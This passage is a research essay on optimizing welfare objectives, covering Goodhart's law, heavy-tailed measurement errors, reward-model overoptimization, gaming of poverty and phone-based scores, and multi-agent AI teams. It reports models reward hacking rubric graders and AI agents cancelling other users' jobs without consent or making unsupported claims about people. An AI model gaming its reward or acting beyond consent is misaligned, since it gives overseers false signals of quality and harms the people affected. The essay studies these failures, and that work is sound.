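Narayanan and colleagues suggest a likely cause, which is that the developers fitted separate statistical models to patients with and without cancer, and the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. A reader's comment under their article summarizes a defence of the score, that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and an early transplant may fail because the cancer returns. That could justify making some of them wait, but it doesn't explain why a patient should have better prospects with a tumour than an otherwise identical patient without one.

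The health service developed the algorithm itself, and Narayanan and colleagues believe its developers were doing their best to save lives. More loyal developers would not have changed the five-year limit or the cancer predictions. The scheme treated some patients badly, but it may well have been an improvement overall. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell after it began and that survival after transplants did not worsen. England's four-hour target also did good on average while treating some patients badly.

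### Revising the target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that changing the target when people see something going wrong can work, and that the best goods to name at any moment are those that would add the most value per unit of resources. In the four-good example, these are the scarcest goods. Naming friendship and health was therefore right at the start, and it raised the value of the life from 16 to 20. The mistake was to keep the same target after all four goods had reached 5.

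To stop at the right moment, people would have to know how much of every good there was, including the goods missing from the target. They would also have to check often enough, because the whole improvement would have disappeared by the time the target reached 14. In the model they could recover it by naming knowledge and autonomy next, but in real life a death is permanent, and a friendship may not survive years of neglect.

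The machine must also let people change its target and avoid wasting resources. A wasteful machine could destroy a great deal of knowledge for a tiny gain in friendship before anyone had time to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people have to guard against the worst possible machine of this kind, the safest choice is to turn it off immediately and gain nothing.

Revision can be slow even when the algorithm does nothing to prevent it, as the liver scheme shows. A patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. A revision in 2022 corrected the bias against cancer patients but kept the limit. Changes can also introduce new errors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Ninety Month Review* reports that an "unexpected and untested change" in September 2019 affected how many patients appeared in the matching process.

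By 2025 the scheme was under a full review. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, asked the reviewers to consider giving more weight to years of life beyond the fifth (*Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025). In *NLOS*, its statement on the draft review, the charity complained that some agreed changes had gone unimplemented for more than five years. It also supported adding quality of life to the score, but accepted that nobody had a validated way to measure it for this purpose. In December, ten years after the patient group's objection, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation.

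Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider telling the machine to leave every unnamed good as it is. In the four-good example, knowledge and autonomy would stay at 6, and the system would stop at a life worth 19.48. Every gain in the target would be a real gain. But the machine would have to avoid disturbing goods that nobody had described to it, which they expect to remain difficult. If designers could combine this rule with regular revision of the target, the machine would eventually reach the best state, but the designers would have to meet the requirements of both methods.

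### Minimum levels and safeguards

Designers could instead set a minimum for each good. If the system in the four-good example had to keep every good at 4 or above, it would produce 5.83 each of friendship and health and 4 each of knowledge and autonomy. That life is worth 19.66, close to the best possible. A minimum of 5 would give exactly the best result, but a minimum of 6 would be impossible because it would need 144 units of resources.

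In this example the system leaves knowledge and autonomy at the minimum, so designers should set it at a level people could accept permanently, not one meant for emergencies. They also have to identify every good that needs a minimum. If they set a minimum of 4 for knowledge but forgot autonomy, autonomy would still fall to zero, and the life would be worth 16.96. Requiring many minimums at once also produces false alarms when the measures are noisy, as California's rule for rewarding schools did.

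Ruan and colleagues propose safeguards that are "non-compensatory", meaning that a large gain in one domain cannot make up for a serious loss in another. They would normally approve or expand an AI project only if it met five conditions:

- It improves flourishing overall, compared with what would have happened without it.
- No important domain falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No group that the project substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
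- The result holds up under other weights, measures and time periods.
- No feasible alternative does better.

They imagine a company where AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, while employees lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. Managers might call this a success in an ordinary business review. The safeguards would require the company to redesign the project, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or giving workers more say in how they use the AI.

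These rules would catch many errors in the weights, because a neglected domain would eventually cross its threshold. They are less able to protect a good that isn't a domain. Knowledge appears in Parfit's and Rice's examples but is not one of Ruan and colleagues' six domains, so a project could pass every threshold while people learned less and less. The condition about affected groups might still catch this if people can report losses the framework didn't anticipate and someone has the authority to act on those reports. The last condition also depends on somebody thinking of the better alternative.

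Changing the formula is not enough, because no formula can protect a good that it doesn't contain. Ruan and colleagues cite the Flourishing AI Benchmark's geometric mean as a way to stop strong results in one domain from hiding weak results in another. It does so only partly, since scores of 10 and 2.5 have the same geometric mean as two scores of 5, and doubling one good therefore still makes up for halving another. Whether a system maximized the sum or the geometric mean of friendship and health, it would end with knowledge and autonomy at zero.

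Ruan and colleagues intend the safeguards as a "structured decision aid" for people judging a project. A system that maximized flourishing directly would need the same limits in its objective, and someone would have to define each "unacceptable loss" precisely enough for the system to recognize it.

### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Designers could lengthen a list that is too short. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information an objective would need before a very capable system could safely maximize it. Their argument applies to fixed objectives that score only outcomes. It does not cover objectives that score the system's actions, for example by how closely they match what a person would do.

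Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. An untrained robot that knows nothing about the world or what people want would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, which would probably be disastrous. They set the threshold for catastrophe between these two outcomes, so a system causes a catastrophe only if it leaves people worse off than the useless robot would.

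Their main theorem assumes that the system understands its environment and maximizes the objective fully. The designer has to write the objective without knowing which outcomes will turn out to be achievable, and whether an outcome is achievable has nothing to do with how good it is. Knowing the value of one outcome also reveals nothing about the value of any other. To avoid catastrophe under these conditions, the objective must satisfy

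information about what people want ≥ D / p

where D is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out an acceptable outcome, and p is the highest chance that any particular outcome will be achievable. The division by p is there because describing one good outcome isn't enough. The designer also has to provide alternatives for when that outcome is out of reach.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, and we want the system to reach an acceptable one at least half the time. D is then about 4 bits. If any given outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or about half a megabyte, which is quite manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might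 need to describe millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are rough illustrations, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends heavily on them.

The assumption that one outcome's value reveals nothing about another's is also too strong for human welfare. If losing a friend would be bad for someone this week, it would probably be bad next week too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes, where learning the value of one reveals the value of the whole group. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all out of reach. That assumption doesn't hold for a group as broad as "people keep their friends", because if one way of keeping a friendship fails, another may work.

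The theorem gives a reason to doubt that the written list could ever be enough on its own, though it doesn't show that a welfare objective must end in catastrophe. Six names and six weights contain very little information, so the objective's safety would have to come mostly from the system's wider understanding of what people mean by words like "friendship" and "health".

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the best behaviour available to a system that knows nothing, and penalize the system for moving too far from it. As long as some of these default behaviours are better than others, even a tiny amount of information about what people want can make the system useful, if the designer chooses the right objective and a strong enough penalty. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its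 earlier version during training, or stop training early.

Limiting a system in this way also limits the good it can do, so Marklund and colleagues suggest looking for methods that let it keep learning what people want while it works. They leave open whether their warning applies to models whose parameters are fixed after training, since such models may not be maximizing anything.

Their theorem proves that a safe and useful level of optimization exists but doesn't specify that level. In the four-good example, stopping at any point before the target reaches 14 leaves the person better off than at the start, and stopping at 10 is best. A designer who could see only the target couldn't find either number.

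## When does raising a measured good stop helping the real one?

A system that maximizes a list of welfare goods can go wrong even if the list names every good and weights them all correctly, because the system has only measures of those goods to work from. Suppose it is choosing among plans to improve a woman's friendships. Each plan has a real effect, which nobody can observe directly, and a score, which is the real effect plus an error. A plan can score well because it would help her or because the error inflates its score.

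### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose the real effects and the errors are independent, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. We should then expect a plan's real effect to be a fixed fraction of its score:

expected effect = score × variance of effects / (variance of effects + variance of errors)

If the true effects have variance 4 and the errors have variance 1, a plan that scores 5 has an expected effect of 4, which is less than its score but still makes it well worth choosing. A plan that scores 10 has an expected effect of 8, so both the shortfall and the benefit double. Part of the winning score is luck, as it was for the small schools in North Carolina, but with errors of this kind a higher score always means a higher expected effect.

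If a phone log adds three contacts to everyone's count, the ranking is still right even though every score is wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant error like this one to show that an imperfect measure need not lead to failure. The risk depends on whether the options that optimization favours also have large errors.

### Why rare, large errors matter most

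Now suppose that for one plan in a thousand, an app counts automated messages as contacts, which adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 to the plan's score. All other errors are as before. The table shows the expected real effect of the plan with the highest score.

| Plans compared | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
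| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

If a system searches 100 plans, probably none of them are faulty. If the same system searches 10,000, about ten are faulty, and it chooses one of them, which scores in the hundreds. That plan's real effect is no better than that of a plan chosen at random.

The fault is a crude example of an error with a heavy tail. A distribution's tails are its far ends. A bell curve has thin tails, so very large errors almost never occur. A power law has heavy tails, because doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, however large the error already is. An exponential distribution lies in between, because each extra point of error makes it rarer by a fixed factor.

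In this example, a great plan has a real effect of 1 and a useless plan has a real effect of 0. To score above 10, the great plan needs an error above 9 and the useless plan needs one above 10. The next table shows how many times more likely the great plan is than the useless plan to pass each threshold.

| Type of error | Score above 2 | Score above 5 | Score above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 | 7 | 110 | 15,000 |
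| Exponential, 8 times rarer with each extra point | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Power law, 8 times rarer with each doubling | 8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With bell-curve errors, a very high score is overwhelming evidence for the great plan. With exponential errors, raising the threshold adds no further evidence. With power-law errors, the evidence weakens as the threshold rises, until a very high score provides almost no evidence about which plan is better.

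In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the same pattern for a goal that lies between 0 and 1. The average goal among the top scorers rises to a plateau when the errors are exponential. When the errors follow a power law, it rises and then falls back to its value without optimization.

### Benign, weak and strong cases

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, name three ways that optimizing a flawed measure can turn out:

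- In the **benign** case, the score tells us less and less about which of the top options is best, but the goal still rises towards its maximum. Bell-curve errors usually lead to this.
- In the **weak** case, the average goal stays short of its maximum however high the score goes.
- In the **strong** case, the average goal falls towards its minimum.

The 2024 paper instead calls a failure weak if further optimization is useless and strong if it does harm. If the goal's average value rises and then falls back to where it started, the failure is strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 definition. The difference matters to the people affected because, in that case, the system has wasted an opportunity but left them no worse off on average than if it had chosen at random.

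Selecting for high scores can push the goal below its starting average only if the errors are related to the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and the largest errors occur mostly where the goal is small. In one version of their formula, the options that score above 20 have an average goal of about 0.0025. Phone records could err in this way if isolated people received the most automated calls. A system that looked for the highest call counts would then find the people with the fewest friends and treat them as successes.

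El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that the loss can be unlimited, even if the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of the goal. This again requires the errors to depend on the goal, with heavier tails where the goal is worse.

Even when a measure correlates highly with the goal, selecting too strictly on it can backfire. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors: selection can become counterproductive once it is stricter than the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of options, where ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.9, that is only about the top half. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal also has heavy tails, selection can remain useful at much stricter cutoffs, because some of the very high scores are then real. In one such example, selection became counterproductive only at about the top one in four million.

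El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, measured and real satisfaction correlated at 0.8, but the algorithm with the best measured result gave the user less than 2% of the satisfaction that the best candidate would have. This toy model illustrates a risk for any system that improves people's lives, since such a system changes the people it measures, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard it as compelling evidence about real systems.

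Nobody knows which of these cases describes real measures of welfare. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice, but rare errors are hard to find. An auditor who checked 1,000 plans for the fault that affects one in a thousand would have a 37% chance of finding nothing. Some measures are safer by design. Unlike a phone log, a survey answer on a scale from 0 to 10 can't be wrong by more than 10 points.

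### Learned scores that peaked and fell

A learned scoring model can fail at extreme values even without random error, as the test did in the drill example. If longer answers were always better in the examples it learned from, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length people want. Gao and colleagues suspected this kind of extremal divergence in their experiment.

Their 2022 experiment used a scoring model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard because having people judge every answer would have cost too much. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller scoring models to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller scoring models, either by further training or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The score from the smaller scoring model kept rising, while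 the gold score peaked and then fell.

For the method of keeping the best of n answers, the change in the gold score followed a simple curve:

change in gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is how far selection has moved the model's answers from its usual ones, and α and β are fitted to the results. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. But d grows slowly with the number of answers, n, because d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Going from the best of 10 answers to the best of 1,000 only about doubles d. Gao and colleagues chose the gold-score formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

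Larger scoring models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of comparisons by using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and training smaller scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain only 40% larger than 600 do. They conclude that the distance developers let optimization move a model should grow no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data.

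Both experiments measured the gap between two models, so neither would have revealed it if the gold model also overvalued long answers. The fall in Gao and colleagues' gold score is still good evidence that a learned measure can fail when a system optimizes it hard, because the gold model defined the goal exactly in that experiment.

A welfare score would combine several measures, and they may not all fail at once. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied scores made from several simpler reward models, each capturing a different aspect of good writing. Each component had its own point beyond which raising it stopped helping, and that point depended on how the components were correlated. A system could therefore raise contacts per week too far while its measure of health was still a good guide.

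### Training against rubrics

Training against a rubric is the closest current practice to optimizing an objective list. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for a good answer, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". A grading model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Rubrics are used to score answers rather than lives, but the steps of listing, measuring and adding are the same.

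Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the grader's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the grading. When a weak grader scored answers to medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met at first, and 65% by the end of training. Training increasingly favored answers that the grader wrongly credited, so its errors did not act like independent noise. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's performance peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain.

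With a better grader the figure stayed between 15 and 21%, and performance on the benchmark kept rising to the end of training. But while the three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when they compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. This is partly the problem of omitted goods, since 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including things and very little penalized errors or padding.

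Training a model to raise its total score across many criteria can make its answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics, then tested it on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. The model's score on ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

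The researchers found the incentive by editing the original model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the same criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. The model trained this way scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the original model's score. The result gives some support to Ruan and colleagues' rule that a gain in one domain should not make up for a serious loss in another.

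Training on added-up criteria did not fail everywhere. In writing tasks, the corresponding score on criteria outside the training rubric rose by 16 points, and the researchers do not know why. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found a milder version of the problem in general chat. As the total rubric score rose, the model became less concise. Its score on an independent benchmark rose from 61.8 to a peak of 70.8, then fell to an average of 67.4 late in training. Comparing answers separately on each type of quality, and giving each type equal weight, raised the late average to 72.5.

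Xia and colleagues' medical model's score barely declined after its peak. However, they tested it with the ordinary version of the benchmark used in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. In that paper, scores on the ordinary version rose even as performance on the physicians' criteria collapsed, so a steady score can't rule out harm that the benchmark doesn't measure.

Training a model on cases like those in a test may also raise its score without improving its behaviour more generally. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models this way and found that they did better on a test of misbehaviour but not on separate audits. Training a model on a quite different task, advising people about ethical dilemmas, also cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. A developer who saw only the test score could easily have thought that the first method had improved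 the models' behaviour in general.

### Stopping early

In the example with faulty plans, comparing 100 plans instead of 10,000 raises the expected effect of the winning plan from 0 to 4.1. Ending training sooner can help in a similar way. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting point worked much like stopping early and did not raise the highest real performance the model reached.

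It is hard to know when to stop, because the measured score usually keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning signal that can be calculated without an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. Once that likelihood stopped rising, the model had usually stopped improving. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger checkers' rubric scores.

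The signal can detect a model exploiting a poor grader, but it relies on the rubric being right. With the better grader, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though the checkers preferred the original model's answers when they judged without the rubric. Stopping can also come too late. In a repeat of the medical training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

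*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that limits on how far a model moves are weaker when the scorer's errors have heavy tails. Suppose the scorer overrates a one-in-a-million answer by 1,000 points. A model that gives this answer 1% of the time raises its average score by 10 points. Yet by the usual measure of distance, it has moved less than if it had picked the better of two answers each time. The limit prevents most of the harm here, but it still lets the model earn a high score without doing any good.

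### Capping each good

A cap sets a level above which a higher score earns no more reward. Suppose the system treats every plan that scores 5 or more as equally good and picks among them at random. With 10,000 plans, the cap raises the expected effect from 0 to about 4.3, because a faulty plan can only tie with the good ones, which are far more numerous. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* describes a method that rewards a model with the estimated probability that people would prefer its answer to a reference answer. The paper attributes stable training to the fact that this reward can't exceed 1.

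Moskovitz and colleagues capped each component of a combined score separately. Their method adjusts the weights during training to keep every component within the range where it is useful. In a welfare score, for example, contacts above 15 per week might add nothing, so that the system could raise the score only by improving other components, such as health.

Finding the right level for each cap takes a better measure than the one being capped. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes finding it by training models without any limit, comparing the results with a gold model, repeating this several times and taking the most cautious estimate. Doctors had to count deaths as well as measure blood sugar to learn that the moderate blood-sugar target in ACCORD was safer. The useful range of one component also depends on its correlation with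 the others, so designers can't safely set a cap for friendship while ignoring what the system is doing to health.

A cap also doesn't correct measurement errors below it. A lonely man whose phone logs 15 automated calls a week would reach the cap for friendship, and helping him make friends would no longer raise the system's score.

### Using several measures

If the system scored every plan with two separate measures and used the lower score, a faulty plan would win only if both measures failed on it. If the faults were independent, that would happen for one plan in a million. The plan chosen from 10,000 would then have an expected effect of about 7, which is better than stopping early or capping the score would achieve. If the two measures shared the same fault, the expected effect would again be close to zero.

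Developers use this idea when they train several scoring models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this reduces overoptimization, but later work has found that errors the models share can persist. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest why. Their better grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the types of mistakes were the same and occurred in almost the same proportions. For example, both graders tended to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

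Measures that fail for different reasons should work better than several measures of the same kind. Phone records and interviews with a person's friends have little in common, so it would be hard to find a plan that raised scores on both without improving any friendships. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) adds variety with less effort by ignoring a random selection of criteria each time it scores an answer, so that a model can't rely on any particular one. In Xia and colleagues' chat experiment, ignoring half the criteria raised the late average from 67.4 to 69.5, but this method can't reveal a mistake that affects every criterion.

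### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot use any of this to determine beforehand how much optimization is safe. They reason that training never produces a system that satisfies its objective perfectly, and that no objective fully captures what its designers want. The effect of further optimization then depends on the tails of the resulting gap, which nobody can calculate because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. They conclude that the strong case is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI and that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

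The conclusion about location is partly right. We can learn something about the gap without a formula for friendship by asking people whether a plan helped them. Gao and colleagues predicted the curve for 60,000 answers from results for 1,000, and Aouad and colleagues can say roughly how the safe amount of optimization grows with the data. However, their experiments relied on a gold model that could judge as many answers as the researchers liked, and Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve. They leave tests with human preferences to future work. A developer who checks a few thousand real friendships could find the breaking point if the measure deteriorates gradually, but not if the failure comes from a fault too rare to appear in the sample.

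The claim about a default is weaker. Not knowing how heavy the tails are is a reason to take heavy ones seriously, but it isn't evidence that they are heavy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems cover particular distributions, and the outcome depends on how heavy the errors' tails are compared with the goal's. Maier and colleagues reply that when a goal is complex, the gap between the measure and the goal can grow along many dimensions. That is plausible and fits the medical rubrics, but not the writing rubrics. A measure with a fixed maximum also can't produce the enormous errors that the worst cases require.

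The proposed remedy is to stop early, leaving a safety margin, or to limit a model's capacity so that it can't optimize past a certain point. But if nobody knows where raising the measured good stops helping the real one, nobody can tell whether the margin is large enough. A lower limit is still safer than a higher one in most of the cases here, but it gives up more of the good the system could do.

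Developers could instead increase optimization of the measured good in small steps and check the real good after each one. They would then discover the point where further optimization does harm shortly after passing it, which is acceptable if they can undo the damage. They could safely take larger steps with contacts per week than with life expectancy, because harm to friendships shows up much sooner.

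## Where do conflicting human interests return around an AI system?

Increasing optimization in small steps is safe only if developers get honest information about how people are doing. Even without tutors who want a bonus, a single AI system gets its data from people, some of whom can gain from a distorted measure. If a welfare score determines who gets help, people have a reason to look worse off than they are. Organizations that supply data may want it to show progress, like the English ambulance services that "corrected" their response times. Developers have a stake too, because they choose the measures and report the results.

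### Poverty scores in Colombia

In the 1990s Colombia began using a computer program to identify families poor enough for subsidized health insurance. The central government wrote a questionnaire about housing, utilities, education, income and family members, and the program turned each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Families in towns and cities qualified if they scored 47 or less. Municipal officials ran the interviews and entered the answers.

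*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) studied the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. At first, many local officials held extra interviews before elections, when voters often thought that an interview was enough to qualify. Sometime after July 1997, the government gave local officials the scoring formula. From 1998, far more people scored just below the eligibility cutoff of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew in later years.

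A recession in 1999 would not have produced a sharp break at exactly 47, even if it made more families poor. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys, whose answers did not affect anyone's benefits, and found no break in 1997 or 2003. They roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget.

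Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and usually got the same results, so the program mostly worked and most of the manipulation must have been in the answers. Families reportedly hid belongings or borrowed children, but the clearest evidence points to officials. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The break at 47 was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, which suggests that politicians were using the benefits to win votes.

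In this case, the organizations that supplied the data gamed a program that had no interests of its own. A far more capable system that trusted the same data would have made the same mistakes.

### A worked example of strategic classification

Strategic classification is the problem of choosing a rule for judging people who will change their behaviour in response to it. Hardt and colleagues introduced the term in *Strategic Classification* (2015), which treats the problem as a game. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people know the rule and can spend effort or money to change the information it uses.

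Suppose an AI system pays lonely people a weekly allowance for outings and reduces it by b dollars for each contact in their phone logs. People can hide contacts, for example by using a second phone. Hiding k contacts is as much trouble as losing ck²/2 dollars, where c is larger for people who find it harder. Someone who hides k contacts gains bk dollars, so they do best by choosing

contacts hidden = b / c

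At that point, hiding any more would be more trouble than it was worth.

Suppose b is $2. Ana has 6 contacts a week and her c is 1, so she hides 2 and her log shows 4. Ben has 10 contacts, but he is good with phones, so his c is only 0.25. He hides 8, his log shows 2, and the system ranks him as lonelier than Ana. The ranking is wrong because Ben finds it easier to hide contacts than Ana does. If everyone found it equally easy, they would all hide the same number, and the system could add it back.

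A designer who expects this can reduce b. At 50 cents per contact, Ana's log has 5.5 contacts on average and Ben's has 8, so the ranking is right again. But the allowance now depends less on how lonely people are. The designer could also give more weight to a measure that is harder to fake, even if it would be a worse guide to loneliness among honest people.

Finding the best rule can be very hard when there are many people and many measures. Hardt and colleagues proved that for some kinds of manipulation cost, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large populations. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar result for the easier problem of finding a rule that no small change would improve. Designers can still look for a rule that does better than one that ignores manipulation.

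### Phone habits in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this idea on 1,557 people in Nairobi. Some Kenyan lenders decide whom to lend to based on how applicants use their phones, and the researchers built an app that collected similar data. They first paid participants to change one habit at a time, such as sending more texts, to measure how easy each habit was to change. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones.

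The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings a week if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. They randomly assigned people to a standard formula or to one that accounted for manipulation, and either hid the formula or disclosed it. One disclosed formula in the study's online appendix (2026) paid 200 shillings, plus 5 for every 10 calls made, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 evening texts.

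The standard formula for income rewarded people for making calls and penalized them for sending texts, because high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The formula that accounted for manipulation cut the texting penalty to about a quarter of its size. The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged over several characteristics.

| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
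|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Formula that allowed for manipulation | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Telling people the formulas raised the standard formula's error by 23%. After disclosure, the formula that accounted for manipulation had 13% less error than the standard one. A later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), reports a loss from disclosure of 23% for the standard formula and 9.3% for the one that accounted for manipulation.

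These formulas were inaccurate even when nobody was gaming them. Phone habits explained only about 2% of the variation in people's incomes, and the typical error was larger than the average payment of about $3. The study is good evidence that designers can reduce the damage from gaming, but it doesn't show how much damage gaming would do to an accurate measure. The model also assumes that people change the measure without changing what it is meant to measure. But if a reward for contacts led people to spend more time with their friends, they might benefit.

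### The developer's stake

A developer can profit from a distorted measure without falsifying any data. Suppose a company that owns a messaging app builds a system to improve its users' friendships. The company could measure friendship by messages sent or by evenings spent together. More messages bring in more advertising revenue, so the company has a reason to prefer counting messages. A system that maximized messages would serve the company's interest even if the system had no interests of its own.

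The company can also choose which results to publish. Suppose it tracks 20 independent measures of well-being and its system affects none of them. If each has a 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. The company could publish only that result, which would be accurate but could mislead readers into thinking the system improves well-being.

This argument is based on incentives rather than a documented case, but people in charge of public measures have had similar conflicts of interest. In Colombia, for example, mayors' administrations ran interviews that could win votes for the mayors' parties.

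### Teams of AI agents

Developers increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which could recreate some of the problems of an institution even if every agent behaves well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. A single agent did all the work in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model and working towards the same goal.

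With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's software, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on patient data, to notice that it was missing cases, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, the average gap was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The adjustment shows only an association, because the researchers did not randomly assign which agents would test the software. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the gap was between 3 and 17 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of it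 for only one model.

More loyalty would probably not have closed the sepsis gap, because none of the agents had a private stake in the result. The manager gave each programmer one part of the software to finish, and the programmers tended to stay within their parts even when they saw that patients would be harmed. This failure is closer to misspecification than to gaming, because dividing the work seems to have created eight smaller targets that gave too little weight to the safety of the whole.

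Conflicts of interest are more likely when AI agents work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied 77 scenarios in which users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs each user had their own agent, and in others a single coordinator served everyone. When users shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator.

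Some of the agents' behaviour looked like rivalry. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. In group orders and bookings, more than half of the Claude teams made at least one unsupported claim about a person. But Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that either behaviour caused the poor results. Runs in which agents interfered with other users' jobs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference.

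Much of the loss seems to have come from poor coordination. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In group orders and bookings, the agent that completed the purchase had almost always been sent the most important request but often had not read it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran the cases unchanged. The agents still served different users, so the cases that now succeeded did not require anyone to give up a competing interest.

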